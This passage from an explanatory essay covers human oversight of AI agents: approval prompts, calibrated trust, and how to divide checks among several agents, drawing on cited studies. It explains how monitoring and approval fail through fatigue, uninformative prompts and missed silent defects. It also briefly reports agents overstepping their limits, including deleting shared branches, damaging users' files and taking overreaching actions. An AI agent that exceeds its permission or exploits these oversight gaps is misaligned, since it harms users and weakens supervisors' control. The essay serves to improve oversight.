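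The problem with approval prompts is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understood permission screens for phone apps, and that people accepted consent dialogs because they looked like familiar boilerplate. Agents make approval harder because whether an action is harmful may depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a customer list and sending an email can each be acceptable, but emailing that list to a stranger is not. A supervisor who sees only the email prompt may have no way to tell whether the email is harmful.

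Even a prompt to approve a single command may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Even a user who read the prompt carefully would have to open the script to see what it does.

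Fewer prompts should leave more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that it is therefore safest to ask about only some actions. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when this holds. People catch 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose a filter cuts the number of prompts enough to keep people at 17%. Late in a session, they would then catch more dangerous commands than they would without the filter, as long as it passes on at least 30% of those commands, since 30% of 17% is about 5%. But even if the filter passed on every dangerous command, people would catch only 17% of them, so the filter would have to block many itself.

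In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful. A second group received only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight of the harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the people who saw all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people asked about everything. However, some of this third group joined later without random assignment, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone.

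It may matter more that each decision is larger and easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, notes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while requests to approve a plan or a file edit show much more. This may partly explain why users reject so many plans. No experiment described here has tested it directly, for instance by hiding the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a command prompt for others.

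The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started with the automated check instead of a prompt for each command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% only if such reviews are rare and informative enough for the person to actually examine the change.

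Plan approval helps only if the plan names the steps that matter. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user would probably have approved a plan that just repeated the request, whereas a plan that listed the shared branches for deletion would have given them a chance to refuse.

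## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

How closely a developer should read an agent's plan depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes. She rarely knows the exact rate, so she relies on an estimate. Her trust is well calibrated if her estimate matches the actual rate.

The idea of calibrated trust goes back to Bonnie Muir. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes her 1987 advice that a supervisor should set trust "to a level corresponding to" a machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. The supervisor therefore needs to have an accurate expectation of the machine and act in line with it.

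Trust can be too high or too low for what a system can do. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call the first *overtrust* and the second *distrust*, though *undertrust* is also a common term for the second. Overtrust can lead people to rely on a system that cannot do the job. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust can lead people to give up a useful system, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

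### Right on average, wrong about each system

Suppose system A gets 90% of its outputs right and system B gets 70% right. A supervisor who expects 80% from each is correct on average but can't tell which system is better. This supervisor's trust has low *resolution*, Lee and See's term for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

Resolution matters most when the supervisor can check only part of the work. Suppose each system produces 100 outputs, so A makes 10 errors and B makes 30, and the supervisor has time to check only 40 of the 200. She checks 40 outputs from the system she trusts less, or 20 from each if she trusts them equally. The next table shows how many errors she finds on average.

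| Expected reliability of A | Expected reliability of B | Average | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 12 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 8 |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 12 |

In the first three rows, the average expectation is exactly right, but the number of errors found varies threefold. In the last row, the supervisor undertrusts both systems by 30 percentage points but finds as many errors as the perfectly calibrated supervisor, because she ranks the systems correctly. Her low expectations would hurt her in other decisions, such as whether to use system A at all.

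Telling good outputs from bad ones within a single system would help even more. If the supervisor could recognise the doubtful outputs, her 40 checks might find all 40 errors. But as Cancro and colleagues point out, a person who knows only that a system was 99% accurate in testing can't tell whether it is wrong in the current case. They therefore treat calibration as a decision about each recommendation, which requires further information, such as how closely the case resembles those the system was trained on.

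Lee and See add that trust can be more or less *specific*. Functional specificity means that trust reflects what a particular part or mode of a system can do. Temporal specificity means that it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A simple model shows how trust can lack temporal specificity. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, describe a formula by Guo and Yang that predicts a person's trust as

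trust = α / (α + β)

where α grows with each success and β with each failure. Suppose both start at 1 and every event adds 1. After 99 successes, predicted trust is 99%. If a faulty update then makes the system fail ten times in a row, predicted trust is still 90%. The formula can react faster if failures count for more than successes, but a person whose trust followed this version would go on relying on a broken system.

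### How the measures can disagree

Researchers measure trust as an attitude by asking people about it. A questionnaire at the end of a session gives only one overall answer. Ratings after each trial show when trust changed, so they can distinguish someone who lost trust at the first failure from someone who lost it gradually. However, asking repeatedly may make people think about reliability more than they otherwise would.

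Other measures record behaviour, such as how often a person agrees with correct advice and how often with incorrect advice. Researchers can also count how often the person overrides the system's action with their own, or checks the evidence before deciding. Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) note that over-reliance on an autonomous system can appear as a failure to correct significant deviations. To use that measure, a researcher has to know which deviations needed correcting, since few overrides may only mean that the system performed well.

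Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 outputs right, and its supervisor expects exactly that. She checks 20 outputs at random and finds the expected four wrong. She rejects those four and accepts the other 96.

| Measure | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of reliability | 80% | Perfectly calibrated |
| Agreement with correct outputs | 80 of 80 | No undertrust |
| Agreement with incorrect outputs | 16 of 20 | Serious over-reliance |
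| Overrides | 4, all justified | Sound judgement |
| Checks | 20 of 100 | Depends on the cost of errors |

If a check takes 1 minute and an unnoticed error wastes 3 minutes, checking an output saves an average of 0.6 minutes, less than the check takes, so she should have checked nothing. If an error wastes 10 minutes, each check saves an average of 2 minutes, and she should have checked everything. Whether her 20 checks were too many or too few therefore depends on how much time an unnoticed error wastes.

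Her overall agreement rate was 96%, while the system was right 80% of the time. These two figures should not simply be equal. Rejecting more outputs to make them match would not have helped, because she would have had to reject 16 more without opening them, and about 13 of those would have been correct.

Questionnaires about a person's general attitude to automation can be even worse at predicting behaviour. Lee and See report a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale designed to measure how prone people are to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Choosing supervisors with low scores for this task would therefore have meant choosing the people who missed more failures. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at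 adjusting their trust to the particular machine.

### One unreliable aid among several

A supervisor of several systems needs a separate expectation for each. Trust is *component-specific* if a failure in one system changes trust only in that system, and *system-wide* if it also changes trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the evidence for both.

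Early experiments by Lee and Moray found that trust can be specific to one component of a system. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed, and participants' trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

Later experiments with aircraft gauges mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. People appeared to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the 2010 journal article on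 this research used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and reported that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

Rice and Geels still found system-wide trust when they used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one, and removed the tracking task. They used four because one faulty aid out of two is half the system, so some spillover may seem natural. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave people information and feedback about four aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. This improved performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

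Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges and eight aids, one of them 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. Both false alarms and misses by the faulty aid made people depend less on the perfect ones. False alarms did more harm, reducing both people's readiness to act on the other aids' warnings and their readiness to do nothing when those aids were silent.

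The errors caused by system-wide trust change with the number of systems. If people averaged two aids that were 100% and 70% reliable, they would expect 85% from each, which is 15 points too low for one and 15 too high for the other. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, the average is about 96%, so people would undertrust each good aid by only 4 points but overtrust the bad one by 26. A supervisor who judges a large fleet as a whole may therefore waste little effort on the good systems but still miss the bad one. Real people don't average this neatly, but they may still err in the same direction.

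Making the systems easier to tell apart has had limited success. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested system-wide trust in people who supervised several agents. As Lopez and colleagues report, feedback on each component's performance led people to distinguish between components, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the rest. Kluck and colleagues also found system-wide trust in people given four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size.

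### When a failure should lower trust in other systems

It is sometimes reasonable for a loss of trust in one device to spread to others. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust overall in five automated devices on the aircraft, including the autopilot and the landing gear. A second survey gave a similar result when 120 people imagined a rental car and some were told that its low-fuel light had come on by mistake. People with stronger negative feelings about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed.

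But the participants knew nothing else about those devices, and a passenger may reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty masks maintains other equipment badly. The surveys also measured only what people said about an imagined trip. They are weaker evidence of a mistake than the gauge experiments, where people could learn from experience that the other aids were accurate.

To calibrate her trust in each of several systems, a supervisor has to know what the systems share. Suppose her coding agents all run on a new version of the same model, which is equally likely to be good, with errors in 1% of tasks, or bad, with errors in 10%. Before using it, she should expect errors in 5.5% of tasks. If one agent then fails its first task, the chance that the version is bad rises to 91%, and she should expect errors in about 9.2% of tasks from every agent that uses it. If each agent ran a different,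 unrelated version, she would learn nothing about the others from that failure.

### When separate voices changed the ratings

Lopez and colleagues gave the parts of a system different voices to try to make people treat the parts as separate. 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by leaving a room to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. All the automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. During the next 48, the living-room automation was only 60% reliable.

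After each block, participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100. The table gives average ratings and the share of trials in which people used the automation.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
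| Use in other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms also changed, but it rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because those rooms were as reliable as before. They conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust.

If calibration is the aim, however, the group with one voice arguably did better. Trust in one system can be unaffected by the others and still be far too low. The other rooms' automation was perfect, so a rise from 46 to 65 brought trust closer to the automation's actual reliability. People with one voice also ended with a 44-point gap in trust between the reliable rooms and the living room, close to the real 40-point gap in reliability. For people with four voices, the gap in trust was 18 points. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that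 better calibration could explain the rise, though they prefer their own explanation.

The comparison is limited because a trust rating of 65 does not necessarily mean that a person expects 65% of the actions to succeed. Although the two groups' ratings differed, their changes in use did not differ significantly. People rarely took over a room they had already left to an assistant, and did so slightly less in the later block (6% of trials compared with 9%), even though their trust ratings for the living room had roughly halved. A researcher who looked only at overrides might have concluded that people had become more satisfied.

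The students were also under no time pressure and faced no penalty for errors, so they could easily do the work by hand. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may develop component-specific trust under these conditions, whereas time pressure or a second task may push them toward treating all the automation alike. They also note that the few studies that ran over several days found component-specific trust. A supervisor who has worked with the same systems for months may therefore be better than most laboratory participants at judging how much to trust each one, but a supervisor with many systems and little time may be worse.

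### Trust in the team and attention to its members

Researchers have also begun to study trust in a team as a whole. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) validates a scale for it and models how it depends on trust in each member. The correct relationship depends on how the members' tasks fit together. If systems A and B from the earlier example do separate tasks, a supervisor should expect 80% of the team's outputs to be right. If a task succeeds only when both systems get it right, and their errors are independent, the figure is 63%. If either one is enough, it is 97%. A supervisor who averages her trust in the members will therefore overtrust a team that needs both systems to be right and undertrust one that needs only one of them.

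*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) examines how trust in autonomous systems spreads among human operators, and whether it spreads differently between friends than between strangers. This could affect shift changes, when a supervisor takes over systems whose work she has not seen and knows little about them beyond a colleague's opinion.

The supervisor cannot tell from a single team figure which member to check, so she still needs an expectation for each. She also has to divide her checks according to those expectations, and how far she should favour B over A depends on the work. If the outputs are separate, as in the earlier table, she should spend all 40 checks on B. If a failure continues until someone finds it, the square-root rule for checking implies that she should check B about 1.7 times as often as A, other things being equal.

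### Whether calibration should be the goal

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and procedures can't cover every situation. If so, accurate trust is valuable because a supervisor can use the same estimate of an agent's reliability to decide whether to use the agent, how often to check it and how many others to run beside it. If the consequences of an error change, the estimate is still good, even though the best decision may be different.

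The main objection is that accurate trust is only a means to good results, which also depend on other things, such as how well the supervisor would do without the system. Cancro and colleagues describe the ideal as accepting a system's decision when the system is likely to do better than the person, and rejecting it when the system is likely to do worse. A supervisor who would be right 60% of the time on her own should accept the answers of a system that is right 70% of the time, if she has no other information about each case. A supervisor who would be right 90% of the time should not, even though both may have perfectly calibrated trust in the system.

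Workload and the ability to correct errors also matter. The best-calibrated supervisor in the earlier table finds 12 errors. If she has the time or authority to repair only a third of them, she corrects four, the same number as a supervisor who trusts the less reliable system more but can fix everything she finds. A better undo function would help her more than better calibration. Lee's emphasis appears to have shifted in this direction, from designing for "appropriate reliance" in his 2004 review with See to designing for "responsivity and resilience" in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023).

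Results are therefore the better test of an arrangement, but they can take a long time to appear when failures are rare. A supervisor who never checks an agent that fails once a year may have a perfect record for months. If someone asks her how often she expects it to fail and she answers "never", her overtrust is visible before it does any damage. Measuring trust also helps explain a bad result. If a supervisor expected about as many failures as occurred and still couldn't prevent the harm, training her to trust the systems less is unlikely to help, but giving her fewer systems to supervise might.

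## How judging every item shapes laboratory results on trust

Most calibration studies score participants' decisions about individual items. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical test, in which researchers vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it, often by counting how many of its predictions they follow. To collect a decision on every item, researchers have to show the participant every item. These studies therefore measure how well people judge an output once they have opened it, but not how well they choose which outputs to open, as a supervisor who steps in only when needed has to do.

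The share of errors that a supervisor catches depends on both skills:

share of errors caught = share of faulty outputs opened × share of those recognised as faulty

Suppose a developer opens 20% of the faulty outputs her agents produce and recognises 90% of those, so she catches 18% of the errors. Her colleague opens 60% of the faulty outputs but recognises only 50% of those, so he catches 30%. He may need to read only one output in ten to do this, if he knows which agents and kinds of task tend to go wrong. A study that made both of them judge every output would score her at 90% and him at 50%, although he catches more errors at work.

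People who are good at judging a system's output may also be good at choosing which system to check, since knowing how often each one fails helps with both. But a study that has people judge every item can't test this, because they never choose where to look.

### How common the design is

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. They sorted the tasks into seven areas, including medicine, transport and the military. All seven included studies of decision aids, whose advice a person can follow or reject. Studies of systems that did the job for the person mostly concerned self-driving cars, and one used an automated player of the video game Pong. The papers contained 40 online and 61 laboratory studies, but no field studies.

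*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews 83 papers in which the participant always makes the final decision on the system's output. The review only included papers that met this condition, so it doesn't show what share of all trust research works this way. Its last round of selection excluded 66 papers because no participant made such a decision. Some of those may have studied supervision, while others may only have asked people for their opinion of a system.

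Cancro and colleagues limited their survey to one person supervising one agent and trust in the agent's individual decisions. More recently, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes the judge-advisor paradigm as a widely used setting for research on trust. In it, a person typically makes an initial judgement, receives advice and then makes a final one. The surveys leave little doubt that judging every item is a very common task, though they don't show exactly how common.

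### What else differs from supervising several systems

Studies of this kind tend to share other features that are not found in a busy supervisor's work. The table lists six, with the direction in which each is likely to shift the results.

| In many studies | With several systems at work | Likely effect on the study's results |
|---|---|---|
| Looking is free | Each look takes time from another system | People inspect more and catch more errors |
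| Errors are frequent | Errors may be rare | People stay alert, and most of their objections are right |
| Feedback comes at once | Some errors surface late or never | People learn the error rate quickly |
| There is one system | Systems fail at different rates | Nobody can check the wrong system |
| Sessions are short | Work goes on for months | Could go either way |
| Researchers keep asking about trust | Nobody asks | People think about the system more often |

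Short sessions can hide complacency. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability fell behind only after the first ten minutes, so a ten-minute study would have missed the difference. But short sessions also give people little time to learn which systems deserve trust, which could make participants look worse than an experienced supervisor. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls for more research on how trust develops over time, and Vereschak and colleagues advise researchers to let people interact with a system long enough to record several stages of trust.

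Most of the other features should make participants seem more careful than a supervisor with several systems would be, but low stakes make them seem less careful. A person who loses nothing by accepting a bad answer has little reason to read it, which is why Vereschak and colleagues also want participants to have something to lose. The net effect can therefore differ between studies.

### The same reviewer with frequent and rare errors

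The table shows how the frequency of errors affects the results of a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. It compares 100,000 outputs of which one in five is bad, as might happen in a laboratory, with 100,000 of which one in a thousand is bad.

| | One in five bad | One in a thousand bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 20,000 | 100 |
| Bad outputs caught | 16,000 | 80 |
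| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 1.6% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 92% | 95% |
| Same share if the reviewer accepted everything | 80% | 99.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. When errors are frequent, colleagues would learn to take each flag seriously, and the reviewer does clearly better than someone who approves everything without reading it. When errors are rare, more than 98% of the flags are false alarms, and the reviewer makes about 50 times as many wrong decisions as someone who approves everything.

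Reading every output may still be worthwhile if a missed error does enough harm. Suppose each output takes a minute to read and each false flag causes ten minutes of needless work. Catching one error then takes about 9 minutes when one output in five is bad, but about 31 hours when one in a thousand is.

In signal detection theory, the usual model of such judgements, a reviewer flags outputs that look more suspicious than some threshold. The threshold should be higher when errors are rare, because an output that looks slightly odd is then probably fine. Under the model's standard assumptions, a reviewer with this skill who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible would catch 75% of errors when one output in five is bad, but only 6% when one in a thousand is. If a missed error is a hundred times as bad as a false flag, the 6% rises to 62%.

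A detection rate measured when errors are frequent does not carry over to a reliable system, even if people remain just as attentive and skilled. A low detection rate at work may come from inattention, from people reasonably requiring stronger evidence before reporting an error because errors are rare, or from both.

### Trusting every plan

The mix of good and bad items also affects calibration scores. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people calibrate their trust better when they take part in an agent's work. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

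After each stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. He et al. counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, and scored execution the same way. Calibration was nearly identical in all four groups, at about 50% for plans and 65% for execution. Participants who edited plans reported a higher workload, with more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

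Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score 50%. People came close to doing this, and the two groups that could not edit trusted about 87% of the good plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. If nine plans in ten had been good, the same behaviour would have scored about 80%, and the paper might have reported that people were well calibrated. Readers can learn little from a calibration score of this kind unless they know what share of the items was flawed.

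Distrust also may not have been the right response to every flawed plan. Experts rated the plan for the credit card task as flawed, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Participants therefore had good reason to expect a correct outcome from that plan, even though doing so counted as miscalibrated trust.

Letting people edit plans and correct actions had mixed effects on task success. In the currency task, the original plan combined two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. It never succeeded without an edited plan and succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases with one. In the travel task, the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to more than 20%. But people also made good plans worse. The assistant set an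 alarm successfully in 89% to 95% of cases with the original plan and in 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

The study compares levels of involvement, but continuous review and intermittent intervention also differ in other ways. Participants who couldn't change anything still had to give an opinion on each plan and each execution, so everyone had a reason to read them. A supervisor who can leave an agent alone may never open the plan, and this study can't show how often that would happen.

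### Confident in faulty code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did before accepting an agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a *silent* defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

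Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, but confidence hardly varied. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who fixed a defect rated their solution 4.2 to 4.3 on average, and people who missed one rated it 3.9 to 4.1. In 79% of the misses, the rating was 4 or 5.

The failures rarely came from not looking. The table follows the 71 tasks through the stages of a successful check.

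| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Tested or examined a specific requirement | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but left out refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Many participants ran generic tests or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to help.

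These results suggest that people can't be relied on to find errors even when they look, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a supervisor would look. Participants had one agent, no other work and a request to hand over correct code, so it is unsurprising that they did some extra checking in 92% of cases. On silent-defect tasks, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the problem and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. A developer with three agents would have to take those extra five minutes from the other two. How well she judges an output may therefore depend on how she divides her time, which makes the two skills harder to separate than the formula above suggests.

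Feedback and frequent errors probably helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They checked equally often in both halves but understood better what they found. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap in the questions, a hint that developers don't get when a silent defect surfaces months later.

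The effect of a recent failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, people working with a reliable agent would usually be least watchful when an error arrives, because they would have just seen a long run of correct results. The pattern needs further study before it can be relied on, because only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure, and participants overall caught about as many silent defects before they encountered a visible failure as afterwards.

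Another participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. Professional developers might therefore do better on their own code, even with less time.

### When the simulation stops to ask about trust

Asking people about their trust can also change how often they look. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used a task much closer to intermittent intervention. Each of 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors. The swarm moved by itself, and the person stepped in only to change how far it spread out. A wider formation covered ground faster but detected survivors less reliably. Participants could earn extra points by solving subtraction problems, so attending to the swarm meant giving up chances to earn those points.

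Participants also had to report whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused. A person who would have left the swarm alone for three minutes now had to think about it at least four times in that time. The pause also made these moments safer than real ones, since nothing could go wrong while the simulation was paused.

Williams and colleagues asked participants to report their trust often because they needed many reports to build a model that could estimate a supervisor's trust from the swarm's performance with few questions. They sorted participants into three groups. For 59% of participants, trust showed no clear tendency to rise or fall faster. For 33%, it fell faster than it rose, and for the remaining 8%, it rose faster than it fell. These patterns describe people who had to update their opinion at least every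 45 seconds. A supervisor who returns after half an hour sees many good and bad moments at once and may react differently to them as a whole.

Showing information about trust on the screen causes a similar problem. In *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test environment for trust calibration, participants could see cues about trust throughout. The paper acknowledges that the cues' effect on people's ratings can't be separated from the effect of the system's behaviour. Someone who sees or answers a question about trust every minute may become better calibrated as a result, then lose that benefit when the questions stop.

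### When looking has a price

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave people a second task they could not put off. A simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while the participant kept a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot succeeded in 96% of its attempts when its path was clear and in 75% when something was in the way. Sometimes it asked for help, and the participant steered it by joystick. Otherwise, the participant could leave it alone or interrupt and take over.

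In the first stage, 11 participants each did 60 trials and rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every one. The table gives the average ratings.

| What had just happened | Trust |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeded alone | 7.37 |
| The robot asked for help | 7.03 |
| The robot failed | 6.60 |
| The person interrupted the robot | 6.17 |

Trust was higher after the robot asked for help than after the person interrupted it. People may interrupt because they already trust the robot less, which could explain the difference. Mangalindan and Srivastava's model of the data takes earlier trust into account and still predicts a gap. For a person whose trust stands at 7, it predicts about 7.0 after a request for help in a difficult trial and 6.3 after an interruption. But people may also have interrupted because they had just seen the robot make a mistake, which would lower their trust whether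 or not they took over.

The participants interrupted the robot about half as often (a rate of 0.095) as people in an earlier study from the same laboratory who had no second task (0.173). If the second task caused the difference, studies that give participants nothing else to do overstate how often a busy supervisor would step in. However, these were separate experiments with different participants, so other differences may have contributed.

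Fewer interruptions were not necessarily worse. In the study, the team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed, and scored nothing when the person interrupted. Interrupting therefore made sense only if the robot's chance of failure was above 43%. Even in difficult trials it was only 25%, so participants should have left the robot alone unless the camera showed an attempt going wrong. People in the single-task study may have intervened too often, as people with few robots did in Crandall and Cummings's maze.

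The experiment still shares several features with studies in which people judge every item. It used one robot, failures were common in difficult trials, and a rating after each of the 60 trials drew the participant's attention back to the robot. In the second stage, which had five participants, the robot did not use the ratings to make decisions. It estimated trust from whether participants interrupted and how well they tracked the ball. A robot that used these estimates to decide when to ask for help scored better with most participants than one that never asked. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but the method suggests that researchers can follow trust without constantly asking about it.

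Watching an agent can be mentally demanding even without a second task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a single agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as settings that assume the user's consent. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulation, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load rose. A person who watches one agent this closely may have little attention left for another.

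### Where the laboratory results still apply

When a system calls its supervisor, the supervisor knows where to look, but the outcome still depends on whether they understand the problem. Choosing the right outputs to open can't make up for poor judgement either. A supervisor who opened every faulty output but judged them no better than the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would still let 61% of silent defects through.

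The error rate in laboratory studies may even match what a supervisor who answers alarms sees. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad, and an alarm picks out five outputs, including the bad one. The supervisor opens only those five, so one in five of the outputs they review is bad. If the errors are no harder to recognise than before, 80% of the reviewer's flags are right again. But the laboratory result covers only what happens after the alarm, not errors that never set it off. The laboratory error rate is least realistic for continuous review at work, where someone has to read every output of a very reliable system.

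The objection also applies less to research on complacency than to research on decision aids. In the gauge experiments, looking took attention from tracking and fuel management, and some later studies made people open each reading before they could see it. Such designs measure where people look. Their main weakness for this purpose is that checking a gauge on the same screen takes a moment, while checking a coding agent may take several minutes, including the time to recall what it was doing. People who check gauges often enough may not check often enough when each check takes that long.

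### An experiment that would separate the two skills

To measure both skills in the same people, researchers could vary who chooses the outputs to open and who judges them.

| | Software judges each opened output | Participant judges each opened output |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses what to open | Tests choice alone | Tests the whole job |
| Software chooses what to open | Gives a benchmark | Tests judgement alone |

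Suppose four agents each produce 500 short outputs over several days. One agent gets 6% wrong, one gets 2% wrong and the other two get 1% wrong, which makes 50 errors in all. A participant doesn't know these rates and has time to open 200 outputs. On average, 50 outputs from each agent would contain 5 errors in total, while 200 from the worst agent would contain 12. A good participant would sample all four agents, notice which one fails most and then concentrate on it. Halfway through, the researchers could make a different agent the worst one, to see which participants still check the others.

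Participants should have other paid work to do, so that checking takes time away from it, and each missed error should carry a known penalty. Researchers can then calculate the best checking strategy and compare participants' behavior with it, which answers the objection that a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. Researchers should also record which outputs participants open and for how long, because clicks and keystrokes are a poor measure of inspection. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

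Existing studies are a reasonable guide to who will supervise several systems well if people who score well on judging items also score well on choosing which ones to check. Those studies cover only half of the job if the two scores are unrelated. People may also do worse at the whole job than their separate scores predict. A participant who opens items containing 60% of the errors in one condition, and recognises 50% of the errors shown to them in another, should catch 30% when doing both. A much lower figure would mean that choosing and judging compete for the same attention.

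The same experiment could test the effect of asking about trust. Half the participants would rate each agent after every output they open, and the other half only at the end. If the first group divides its checks among the agents better, studies that ask for frequent ratings give results that are too optimistic about how well people divide their checks in normal work.

Responses to very rare errors would be the hardest to test. If one output in a thousand is bad, a participant who opens 200 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing an error. A university would need hundreds of participants to learn how people respond. A company that operates a large fleet and already records what its supervisors look at could gather as many cases from its ordinary work.

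## Driverless taxis and drones: intervention on request

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, send requests for help to remote assistants, so the assistants don't have to decide which vehicle to look at. Their work resembles the laboratory task of judging one item after another, except that the vehicle's software picks the items.

### What happens when a vehicle asks

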